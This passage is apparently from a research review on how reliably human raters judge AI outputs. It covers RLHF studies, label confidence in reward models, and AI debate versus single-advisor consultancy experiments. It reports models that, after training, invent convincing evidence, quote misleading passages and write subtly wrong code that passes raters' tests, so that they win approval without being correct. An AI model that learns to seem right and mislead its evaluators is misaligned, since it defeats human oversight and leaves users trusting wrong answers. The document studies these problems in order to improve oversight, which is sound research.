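Part of the experiment used QuALITY. A model chose between the right answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, they could see the text the question was about, but these texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many to read in that time. The other part used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

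The 35 raters for the reading questions were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The 10 raters for the programs were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. The researchers started with 45 and 20 people, respectively, and dropped the rest after a trial, some for agreeing blindly with the model and others for cheating or carelessness. The remaining raters were probably more careful than typical annotators.

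The three training runs used different sources of reward. Two runs used reading questions, one with a "task-specific" reward model trained on judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the other with a "general" reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. In the third run, on programming, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest test cases for each problem. This stood in for human approval, because raters in a pilot had relied on two or three simple test cases of their own. Passing the two easiest test cases predicted raters' verdicts almost as well as another rater's verdicts did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

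For each output, raters entered a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% that it was correct. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rater who entered 50% counted as rejecting the output. Raters did not know which outputs came from the trained model, and no rater judged the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Error rate before and after RLHF | False positive rate before and after RLHF |
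|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after all three runs, but the share of correct outputs hardly rose. After the run with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

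The task-specific reward seems to have made outputs more persuasive and also made it harder for raters to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the previous section's illustrative model of persuasion, raters who accept more wrong outputs also accept more right ones, which limits the damage to accuracy. Here, about half the outputs were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false positive rate should have added about 12 points to the error rate. The error rate rose by almost 16 points, which suggests that raters also rejected more of the right answers. This calculation is rough, because the false positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

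There is less data on raters' confidence than on their accuracy. After the model was trained with RLHF, raters gave more confidence ratings of 100% to wrong answers to reading questions. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the programming problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. A developer who kept only ratings of 100% would therefore remove most of the additional mistakes about programs but keep many of those about reading questions.

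These results are not a calibration curve. Wen and colleagues call them preliminary and warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged raters from answering 50%. The published figures for the main runs cover only wrong outputs. If raters' confidence in right outputs rose just as much, their confidence may have distinguished right outputs from wrong ones at least as well as before.

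Most raters made more errors after RLHF, and the increase was not due to reduced effort. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, though the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049) because it covers only 10 raters. Raters used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more test cases.

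Raters' written reasons partly explain why the extra effort didn't help. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, and the rater noticed. After RLHF, arguments defended one answer throughout, and their logical errors were subtler. Both versions of the model invented evidence, which was sometimes nonsense before RLHF but could include convincing statistics afterward. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even a rater who checked the text might be misled.

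Before RLHF, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test case a rater tried, but afterwards some passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official test cases, against 58.3% for the one written before, yet the rater's own tests exposed an error only in the pre-RLHF program. Code written after RLHF was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters had to rely more on testing. It also contained fewer of the lines that raters usually checked first, such as those that might read beyond the end of a list.

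The raters' checks were sensible, but RLHF removed many of the errors the checks could find and left others in place. As a result, an output that passed the checks was less likely to be right than it had been before RLHF. The raters had no way of knowing this and kept trusting the checks as much as before.

In a further experiment on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct rather than for seeming correct. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main runs. Raters judging answers to the reading questions chose "unsure" more often, because this training had not made the arguments more convincing. Raters judging programs became more confident and better calibrated.

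### Whether ordinary RLHF caused the effect

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it was not. During RLHF on the reading questions, the code cut each text to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the cut texts with the full ones, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the cut texts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the text, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

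The model could hardly learn to answer correctly in these conditions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter, whatever the question. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full text, which required a newer model that could read longer inputs. They also changed the prompts and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

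A further run kept the newer model and prompts but cut the texts as before. Accuracy did not fall, but it ended close to chance. Chandna and colleagues count this as an absence of reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy. That definition is narrow for studying how raters judge outputs, because a model whose accuracy stays near chance can still get better at winning approval, and only human ratings would show this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also lacked the computing power to rerun the task-specific version and made only small checks on programming.

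The faults in the programming run were milder. Between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The critics doubt that these faults explain most of the effect on raters who judged programs.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They write that they intended the reward models to be flawed, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, and that they never rewarded or instructed the model to deceive people. They add that training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies, unlike the largest AI developers, cannot afford to train on long texts.

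This is a fair defense of giving the reward model limited information, since few raters would read 5,000 tokens to check one answer. But the raters in the study could at least look up a quotation, which the reward models could not. A shortage of rater time also doesn't explain why the model itself should see only a fragment of the text. The original paper didn't mention either choice, and readers had good reason to think the model had seen what it was arguing about.

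The study therefore gives little support to the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead raters, at least on the reading questions. Its evidence about raters is still good, because the same people judged both sets of outputs under the same conditions, were scored against the same answer key, and accepted far more of the wrong outputs from the trained models. The faults in training limit where this finding applies, since the raters were judging models that had learned to sound right on questions the models mostly could not answer. Deployed models may be in that position on their hardest questions, but the experiment can't show how often.

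Some evidence also comes from ordinary training. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed two openly available models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through successive stages of training. The researchers asked AI raters whether an answer was correct, first showing them only the answer and then adding the model's justification. On school arithmetic problems, the raters at first accepted some of Tulu's wrong answers. After seeing the justifications, they caught 71.7% of these errors from the model before preference training and 60.2% from the model after it. The researchers suspect that preference training makes all justifications more fluent, which hides signs of error.

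Zhu and colleagues compared the AI raters with 19 undergraduates on harder problems and found only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students did not judge outputs from before and after preference training, and the researchers recorded their verdicts but not their confidence.

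### What annotation datasets record about certainty

Preference datasets often record how much better one output is than another, which is different from how sure the rater is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, instructs raters to choose "much better" when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or when the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. Treating the strength of a preference as confidence would misrepresent some raters. One who is certain that one of two correct answers is a little clearer should enter a weak preference, while one who is only 60% sure that an answer contains a disastrous error may reasonably enter a strong preference.

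Options in the middle of the scale are ambiguous too. "About the same" can mean that the rater compared two answers carefully and found them equally good, or that they could not tell which was better. A developer would want to keep the first judgement but might send the second to someone else.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, labellers compared two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers also judged some of the comparisons. For each labeller, they estimated the point on the scale above which 80% of labels would agree with the researchers' own. This crude recalibration allows for labellers who use the scale differently.

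The researchers' opinions were an unreliable standard. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time, although this rose to about 95% where they had discussed the cases. When a confident labeller disagreed with a researcher, the researcher might have been wrong.

Researchers can test raters' confidence without an answer key by having them judge the same comparison twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes 75 comparisons that people made in two separate sessions, choosing which of two responses they would rather receive. They chose the same response both times in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. If errors in the two sessions were independent, these rates would mean that a strong preference matches the person's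 settled view about 85% of the time and a weak one about 71%. Raters can also be consistently wrong, so 85% could overestimate their accuracy on factual questions.

Raters' explanations are a poor substitute for a confidence rating. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and justify their choices. On four trials per person, Wu secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one. The swap went undetected in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had picked an answer connecting Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. Justifications for undetected swaps were as long as those for real choices and were written just as quickly. Some people may have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness.

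In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Some recent studies compare people's stated confidence with how often they agree with an AI judge. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and a model decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, and both rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the 69 comparisons where the model gave its highest confidence rating, it agreed with 97.0% of human verdicts made at the highest confidence and about two-thirds of those made at low confidence. But when the model was slightly less confident, it agreed with confident people no more often than chance. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) describes a larger comparison, with 500 examples at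 each of four levels of human confidence, but it counts the human label as correct by definition. Agreement can't establish accuracy in either study, because a person and a model may both be confident in the same wrong answer.

Nahar and colleagues knew which comments contained a fallacy and of which type, so they could check whether people's ratings were correct. People rated hasty generalisations relatively high for soundness, but with relatively low confidence. They rated slippery slopes and appeals to the majority lower, and with more confidence. So although people were about as confident overall on fallacious comments as on sound ones, their confidence gave some indication of which fallacies they were likely to miss. The language models showed the opposite pattern, reporting more confidence on the types of fallacy they rated as sound.

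Few studies test raters' certainty against known answers, and none of those described here does so for the strength-of-preference scales that developers use in training. A developer who wants to know how often a "much better" rating is right on factual questions would have to test raters on their own set of items with known answers.

### How confidence enters training

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score r and derives the probability that a rater prefers A to B from the gap between their scores:

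P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a rater gives a probability p that A is better. The standard penalty for a label of this kind is

L = −p × ln P − (1 − p) × ln(1 − P)

As the gap grows, this penalty changes at the rate P − p. It is therefore lowest when P equals p, which means that the label asks for a gap of

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

A label of 50% corresponds to a reward gap of zero, 60% to a gap of 0.41, and 95% to a gap of 2.94, about seven times as large. A label of 100%, one of the five options in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, corresponds to an infinite gap.

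When several raters label the same pair of outputs, the best-fitting gap between the outputs' reward scores depends on the average label. For example, if ten raters compare a plain right answer with a persuasive wrong one and seven choose the right answer, the gap depends on that 70% share.

| What the reward model learns from | Average probability for the right answer | Gap in favour of the right answer |
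|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 70% | 0.85 |
| Confidence: 95% from the seven, 60% from the three | 78.5% | 1.30 |
| Confidence: 60% from the seven, 95% from the three | 43.5% | −0.26 |
| Confidence: 95% from all ten | 68% | 0.75 |

Weighting labels by raters' confidence helps when the raters who are right are more confident than those who are wrong. If the reverse is true, the reward model can learn to prefer a wrong answer that most raters rejected, because one wrong label at 95% confidence outweighs four correct ones at 60%. Training the assistant with that reward model would then push it towards the features that made the mistaken raters so confident, such as invented statistics.

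Uniform overconfidence does much less harm. In the last row, raters say 95% and are right 70% of the time, but the gap is almost the same as with choices alone. Whether confidence is worth using here depends more on discrimination than on calibration. This holds only where the reward model can average over many labels. Most comparisons get a single label, and where few similar comparisons balance it, a wrong label at 95% pushes the reward model toward a large gap in the wrong direction.

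According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to record only which output the rater chose, not how confident they were. Training then treats every label as certain, so a near-guess counts as much as a confident choice. The gap between the two outputs' reward scores keeps growing unless conflicting labels on similar outputs, or limits built into the training, stop it. The reward model needs more data to learn which preferences are firm, but raters who are most confident when they are wrong don't get extra weight.

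Meta took a middle course with its Llama 2 models. It subtracted a margin m from the gap between the chosen output (c) and the rejected one (r):

L = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r_c − r_r − m))))

With a larger margin, the reward model must score the two outputs further apart to reach the same low penalty. In the textbook's example, an output rated 5 that beats one rated 2 gets a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefits had shrunk as the models grew.

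Using margins also requires deciding how much each step on the preference scale is worth. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces them equally by default, with 1 for the weakest preference, 2 for the next, and so on. These steps may not match raters' accuracy. If gold items showed that slight preferences were right 60% of the time and strong ones 80%, the matching margins in log-odds would be 0.41 and 1.39, a ratio of more than three to one.

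Tests of whether data on strength of preference improves reward models have had mixed results. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that adding raters' stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised a reward model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over choices alone, which was not statistically significant. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five people put a monetary value on getting the better response for more than 25,000 pairs. Training on these values gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on choices with the Bradley-Terry model, and labelling took only 6% to 10% longer. This suggests that the values contain information about how much people care, though it doesn't show that people put high values on correct answers.

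Discarding low-confidence labels may be a mistake. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that labels below the confidence threshold were less useful than those above it, but that keeping them still made the reward model more accurate. Labels that are right 60% of the time each provide a little information, which adds up over many labels.

Wrong labels are hard to notice once they are in the data. Wu trained reward models on a public preference dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher, by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the two outputs' scores shrank much more. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. If 95% of labels favour A,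 reversing a random 10% of them leaves 86% favouring A. The ideal gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82, but A still scores higher, so pairwise accuracy does not change.

Errors do more damage when they fall on particular kinds of outputs. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, the reward models lost almost all of their signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Persuasive wrong answers may well produce small gaps, because raters who are fooled will favor opposite answers from raters who aren't. Nobody has yet repeated this test with the labels that persuaded raters actually get wrong.

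A developer would not detect unreliable labels from the reward model's own scores. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. Even when half of a model's training labels had been reversed, its picks scored higher as the number of candidates grew. But a reward model trained on the original labels rated those picks no better than random ones. Because the half-reversed labels carried no useful signal, the scores of the model trained on them depended more on response length.

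## Confidence after hearing one AI advisor or two opposing ones

The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues read one argument for one answer and had to find its faults themselves. A second advisor who argues for the other answer has a reason to point out those faults. In the simple model of persuasion described earlier, the effects of two equally persuasive advisors cancel out, and the judge's confidence again matches the judge's accuracy. Four experiments have compared judges who heard one advisor with judges who heard two, and recorded their confidence. Hearing two advisors usually made judges more accurate and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. But in three of the four experiments, judges who said they were very sure were still wrong too often.

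### The four experiments

Two of the experiments used the QuALITY stories, which only the advisors could read. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 from its debating team. All 19 took turns as advisors and judges in 413 sessions. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements on 47 questions from 21 paid judges. They used GPT-4-Turbo for every advisor and had it write 16 drafts of each argument and pick the one most likely to persuade.

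In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. From 650 people they surveyed, they selected 34 who held mainstream views and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The participants judged whether claims were true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then questioned one or two GPT-4o advisors, which could cite scientific sources, and answered again. There were 448 sessions with one advisor and 448 with two.

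For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Each participant took part in one session. Eighty people questioned a single Claude Opus 4.5 consultant, and 92 read a debate between two copies of the model. As in the COVID-19 experiment, everyone gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the session.

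These last debates had no hidden text and no verified quotations. In one, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only funded research and then given up. The debater for the true statement described Concorde's commercial service. Its opponent replied that no reliable supersonic airliner existed and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' claims to judge by.

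### Accuracy

| Experiment | Advisors | Accuracy after one advisor | Accuracy after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate has an advantage of around ten points in four of the table's five rows. In the final version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues added human judges on climate claims and reported an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The evidence from the technology statements is weaker than it looks in the table. The accuracy of people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.028). But the 9-point difference between their final accuracy and the consultancy group's is only slightly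 larger than its standard error.

GPT-4 is the exception because it was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie reveals that the consultant is defending the wrong answer, whereas judges remain somewhat suspicious of an honest consultant. By comparison, human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was not much better in debates, where 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations.

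Both QuALITY teams reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong. With one advisor, the usual problem was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. This happened in 52% of the sessions judges got wrong with human consultants and 74% of those with GPT-4-Turbo. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it. Either way, the consultant's answer looks well supported, so questioning a dishonest consultant can make a judge more confident without making them more accurate.

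A judge in a debate can give some credit to claims that nobody disputes, because the other debater would normally attack a false claim. This works only if that debater is competent. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was that the debater with the right answer overlooked good evidence. Among debates that ended in a wrong verdict, this happened in 46% of those between people and 67% of those between copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

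The COVID-19 figures give a rough estimate of how much of debate's benefit comes from the advisors cancelling each other out. Judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. In the model of persuasion, those rates correspond to b = 0.66 for the consultant's persuasiveness and d = 0.67 for the evidence, so the two counted about equally. Removing b and leaving d unchanged would raise accuracy only from 60% to 63%. Debate raised it to 70%, which requires a d of 1.05. If the model is roughly right, most of the gain came from the better evidence that judges heard in debates. For the human advisors in the QuALITY sessions, the same calculation gives 76% accuracy from cancellation alone, assuming that half the consultants were honest. Judges achieved 84% in the debates.

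Cancellation should matter more for confidence, because persuasion in the model adds more to overconfidence than it takes from accuracy.

### Calibration

Michael and colleagues calculated expected calibration error from the judges' final probabilities. It was 0.11 in debates between people, 0.17 with a human consultant, 0.16 in debates between copies of GPT-4 and 0.17 with a GPT-4 consultant. Chance accounts for part of each figure, since even perfectly calibrated judges who used the whole scale evenly would average about 0.06 in the 154 human debates and 0.07 in the 96 human consultancies. The different sample sizes therefore explain little of the gap between 0.11 and 0.17. But the gap is not much more than one standard error, so by itself it's weak evidence that debate improves calibration.

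Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores in the same experiment. A session's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so entering 50% and stopping at once would earn −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, where the penalty for extra rounds accounts for 0.15 to 0.2. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, and if they had always entered 74% for their chosen answer, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. They actually averaged slightly worse than −1, so their confidence in wrong answers cancelled the whole benefit of being right that often. Debate judges would have averaged −0.63 before the penalty if they had always entered 84%, but they actually averaged about −0.8, so overconfidence still lowered scores in debates, though by less than in consultancies.

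When their confidence was below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident with a human consultant. When it was between 90% and 100%, they were overconfident in all four conditions.

Khan and colleagues found that Brier scores were lower in debate than in consultancy, and that judges were underconfident in both forms of debate. Judges were only slightly more confident in debates than in consultancies, although their accuracy was 10 points higher. They also differed less from one another in debates than in consultancies, where some judges handled dishonest advisors much better than others.

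In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were overconfident with one advisor (consultancy) and with two (debate), especially when their confidence was above 80%. The Brier score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Part of that difference reflects higher accuracy after debate. Subtracting the uncertainty term from the decomposition given earlier, a × (1 − a), removes that part. The term is 0.240 for consultancy and 0.210 for debate, which leaves 0.095 and 0.021, so more than two-thirds of the improvement came from better calibration or better discrimination. Both remainders are above zero, so judges in either condition would have scored better by entering their average accuracy every time.

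That calculation treats the ratings as probabilities, although some judges gave ratings of 40 or less, probably meaning they were guessing. The Brier scores exaggerate these judges' errors in both conditions, so the comparison between one advisor and two is more reliable than either score alone.

The same difficulty affects the technology statements, where the confidence scale ran from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). The table shows mean overconfidence when ratings are read either as probabilities or as positions on a scale from a guess (0) to certainty (100), as described earlier.

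| | Accuracy | Mean confidence rating | Overconfidence if the rating is a probability | Overconfidence if 0 means a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 51.3% | 57.4 | 6 points | 27 points |
| After consultancy | 48.8% | 73.4 | 25 points | 38 points |
| Before debate | 41.3% | 58.2 | 17 points | 38 points |
| After debate | 57.6% | 67.9 | 10 points | 26 points |

Overconfidence grew after people heard one advisor and shrank after they heard two. This holds under either interpretation of what people meant by their ratings, though the size of the overconfidence depends heavily on the interpretation. Hearing one advisor (consultancy) raised people's confidence by 16 points, but their accuracy was no better than chance.

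Confidence also rose after debate, by about 10 points, but some of that rise seems undeserved. Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then judge a different statement about the same technology. These people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who judged the debated statement, but their mean confidence was only 57.1. Reading a debate about a statement seems to make people more confident about that statement in particular, even when they are no more likely to be right. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups started from different levels of accuracy.

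The language models in the same study reacted differently. Claude Sonnet 4 became 1.4 to 6.5 points less confident after every kind of session, including those in which it became more accurate.

### How reliable the most confident judgements were

A developer who can send doubtful cases to a second reader cares most about the confident judgements. In static debates, where the judge only reads a finished transcript, Khan and colleagues discarded every judgement below 75% confidence. Of the 65% that remained, 94% were right. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at this and every other threshold. About 88% of all debate judgements were right, so about 77% of the discarded ones must have been right. The judges had less than 75% confidence in each discarded judgement, so they were underconfident even about the doubtful cases.

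High confidence was less reliable in the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, where judges of human debates who reported at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Flawed questions could explain much of the gap, because the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would reach only 92.5% accuracy. That estimate may be too low, though. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and judges with a true accuracy of 92.5% would have only about a 6% chance of doing so.

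Carro and colleagues applied confidence thresholds to a larger pool of people who had read a debate, either by themselves or before joining a group discussion. Without a threshold, 61.3% of judgements were right. Accuracy rose to 74.0% at a threshold of 75 and to 75.0% at a threshold of 85, where only 27.6% of judgements remained. The other 72% were right about 56% of the time, so confidence separated better judgements from worse ones. But a quarter of the judgements made with confidence of 85 or more were wrong, which is overconfidence under either reading of the scale. This top group contained fewer than a hundred judgements, so its true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower.

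A confidence threshold of 75 gave 94% accuracy in one experiment and 74% in another. The scales had different meanings, and the judges and material also differed. The QuALITY judges were experienced and could rely on quotations that software had checked, while the others were seeing their first debate and had nothing to check claims against. An evaluator who reuses a threshold from a published study therefore can't expect the same accuracy.

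### Why one set of judges was overconfident and another underconfident

The two QuALITY experiments conflict only on the most confident judgements in debates. Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were overconfident at the top of the scale but underconfident below 90%, while the other experiment found underconfidence.

The response scales also differ most at the top. Khan and colleagues capped judges' reported confidence at 95%. If judges who feel 99% sure are right 93% of the time, they are overconfident by 6 points when they can enter 99%, but by only 2 points when they have to enter 95%. The limit would therefore hide most of their overconfidence. The limit can't explain why judgements below 75% confidence were right 77% of the time, so these judges were probably cautious in general.

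Khan and colleagues also used cleaner questions. They kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, then reviewed those by hand. Michael and colleagues also required every careful reader to have chosen the official answer, but they still attributed 13% of the debates that judges got wrong to bad questions. Such questions hurt calibration most when judges are highly confident.

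The experiments also differed in who decided when to stop. Every debate with GPT-4-Turbo had three rounds, whereas the judges in the other experiment could stop whenever they liked. In a third of the human debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could answer the argument that had swayed them. Stopping early could also inflate confidence if a judge's confidence fluctuates from round to round and they stop when it is high, because the numbers they submit will then include too many of the peaks.

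Preparation probably mattered, but it's hard to say how much. The judges of GPT-4-Turbo had training and weeks of practice, and the researchers dropped 9 of the original 30 judges. The other judges learned the right answer after every session, which should have taught them to be less certain, but they remained overconfident at the highest confidence levels.

The advisors are a less likely cause. Judges were overconfident above 90% with both human and GPT-4 advisors, so skilled human persuasion can't be the whole explanation. When Khan and colleagues gave their transcripts to GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, its probabilities were consistently overconfident, while people who read the same arguments about the same questions were too cautious. The model was less accurate than the people and had no 95% limit, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reader.

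Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The limit on the scale and the cleaner questions seem the most likely explanations, because both mainly affect the most confident judgements.

### Judges who start with a belief

The QuALITY judges started near 50%, but people who rate chatbot answers often have an opinion already. A consultant could lead such people to a wrong answer even when they had started with the right one. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%. Sceptical judges improved with both, from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy and from 62.0% to 69.0% after debate. The difference between their two final accuracies could be due to chance.

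The mainstream judges lost accuracy because consultants who were wrong persuaded them. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge began with the right verdict and met a consultant who argued against it. The judge still had the right verdict at the end of only 39.5% of these sessions, compared with 60.9% of sessions in which a sceptical judge was in the same position.

The Brier scores given above combine the two groups. Rahman and colleagues also report a "truth-aligned" shift for each group, which counts confidence in a right verdict as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative. After debate, the shift was +15.3 for mainstream judges and +14.6 for sceptical ones. After consultancy, it was −12.6 for mainstream judges and +6.9 for sceptical ones, though the +6.9 could be due to chance. A gain on this measure doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. A group that is right 70% of the time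 and raises its confidence from 80 to 100 gains on the measure while becoming more overconfident.

Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after hearing AI advice still became more confident. Their confidence rose by about 20 points with one advisor and about 10 points after a debate between two.

The technology experiment shows how an average can hide this problem. Carro and colleagues first asked each person a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all, and grouped people by whether they got it right. After debate, those who had started with the correct general belief were right about 70.2% of the specific statements, with a mean confidence rating of 66.2. Those who had started with the false belief were right about only 44.4% but were, if anything, slightly more confident, with a mean rating of 69.6. Read as probabilities, the ratings are 4 points too low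 in the first group and 25 points too high in the second, so the average of 10 points too high describes neither group well. These figures are imprecise because each group had fewer than 50 people, but a developer who looked only at stated confidence would not have known that the second group was wrong more often.

People's initial confidence may also affect how much debate helps them. Among COVID-19 judges who began with the right verdict and confidence of 40 or less, 40.7% switched to the wrong verdict after consultancy, compared with 11.8% after debate. In the technology experiment, people who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more from debate than the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

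### More persuasive advisors

Debate would be much more useful for oversight if it kept working as models became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They produced 20 debaters of different strengths by using several language models and varying the amount of drafting and revision. They then ranked the debaters by how often they won in a tournament, which required no answer key. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters, but with consultants it became less accurate as they became more convincing.

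According to the researchers, ordinary training already makes models good at arguing for right answers, so selecting the most persuasive drafts helps a consultant more when it is defending a wrong one. In a debate, this selection helps the debater with the right answer more, because that debater can usually find better evidence. In the model of persuasion, stronger consultants increase b and stronger debaters increase d.

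Evidence from human judges supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Khan and colleagues had people judge two weaker debaters on 32 other questions. The judges were less accurate in these debates than in those with GPT-4-Turbo, and the weaker models were also less able to mislead them as consultants. Results for the two weaker models were almost identical, although AI judges had ranked one far above the other. AI judges' responses are evidently an imperfect guide to how persuasive people will find a model.

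None of the four experiments varied persuasiveness in steps and measured human judges' calibration at each step. The closest comparison is between GPT-4 and human advisors in Michael and colleagues' sessions. In debates, accuracy was higher with the more skilled human advisors than with GPT-4 (84% vs. 78%), and ECE was lower (0.11 vs. 0.16). In consultancies, accuracy was lower with human advisors (74% vs. 80%), and ECE was 0.17 with both. This fits the hope that debate makes better use of advisors' skill than consultancy does, for judges' confidence as well as their accuracy. However, the GPT-4 sessions began months after the human debates, when the mix of participants had changed, and human and AI advisors differ in more than skill.

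The missing experiment has become more important since 2023. University debaters were the strongest persuaders available then, but Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI systems were more persuasive than world-champion debaters.

### Hidden texts, earlier null results and trained debaters

The best results come from tasks in which the advisors' only advantage is a text the judge can't see. But an advisor who reasons better than the judge may know something that no short quotation can demonstrate. In the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, judges were overconfident when they felt most certain, which gives limited support to the hope that judges will at least report doubt when they can't follow an argument.

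Those judges could also trust verified quotations, whichever debater presented them. Without quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different version of the story, and the judge could not have noticed. When Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges, accuracy fell if debaters could only argue, and it was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Of 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Accuracy was much lower in the debates about technology, which had no quotations, but the subject, judges and models also differed.

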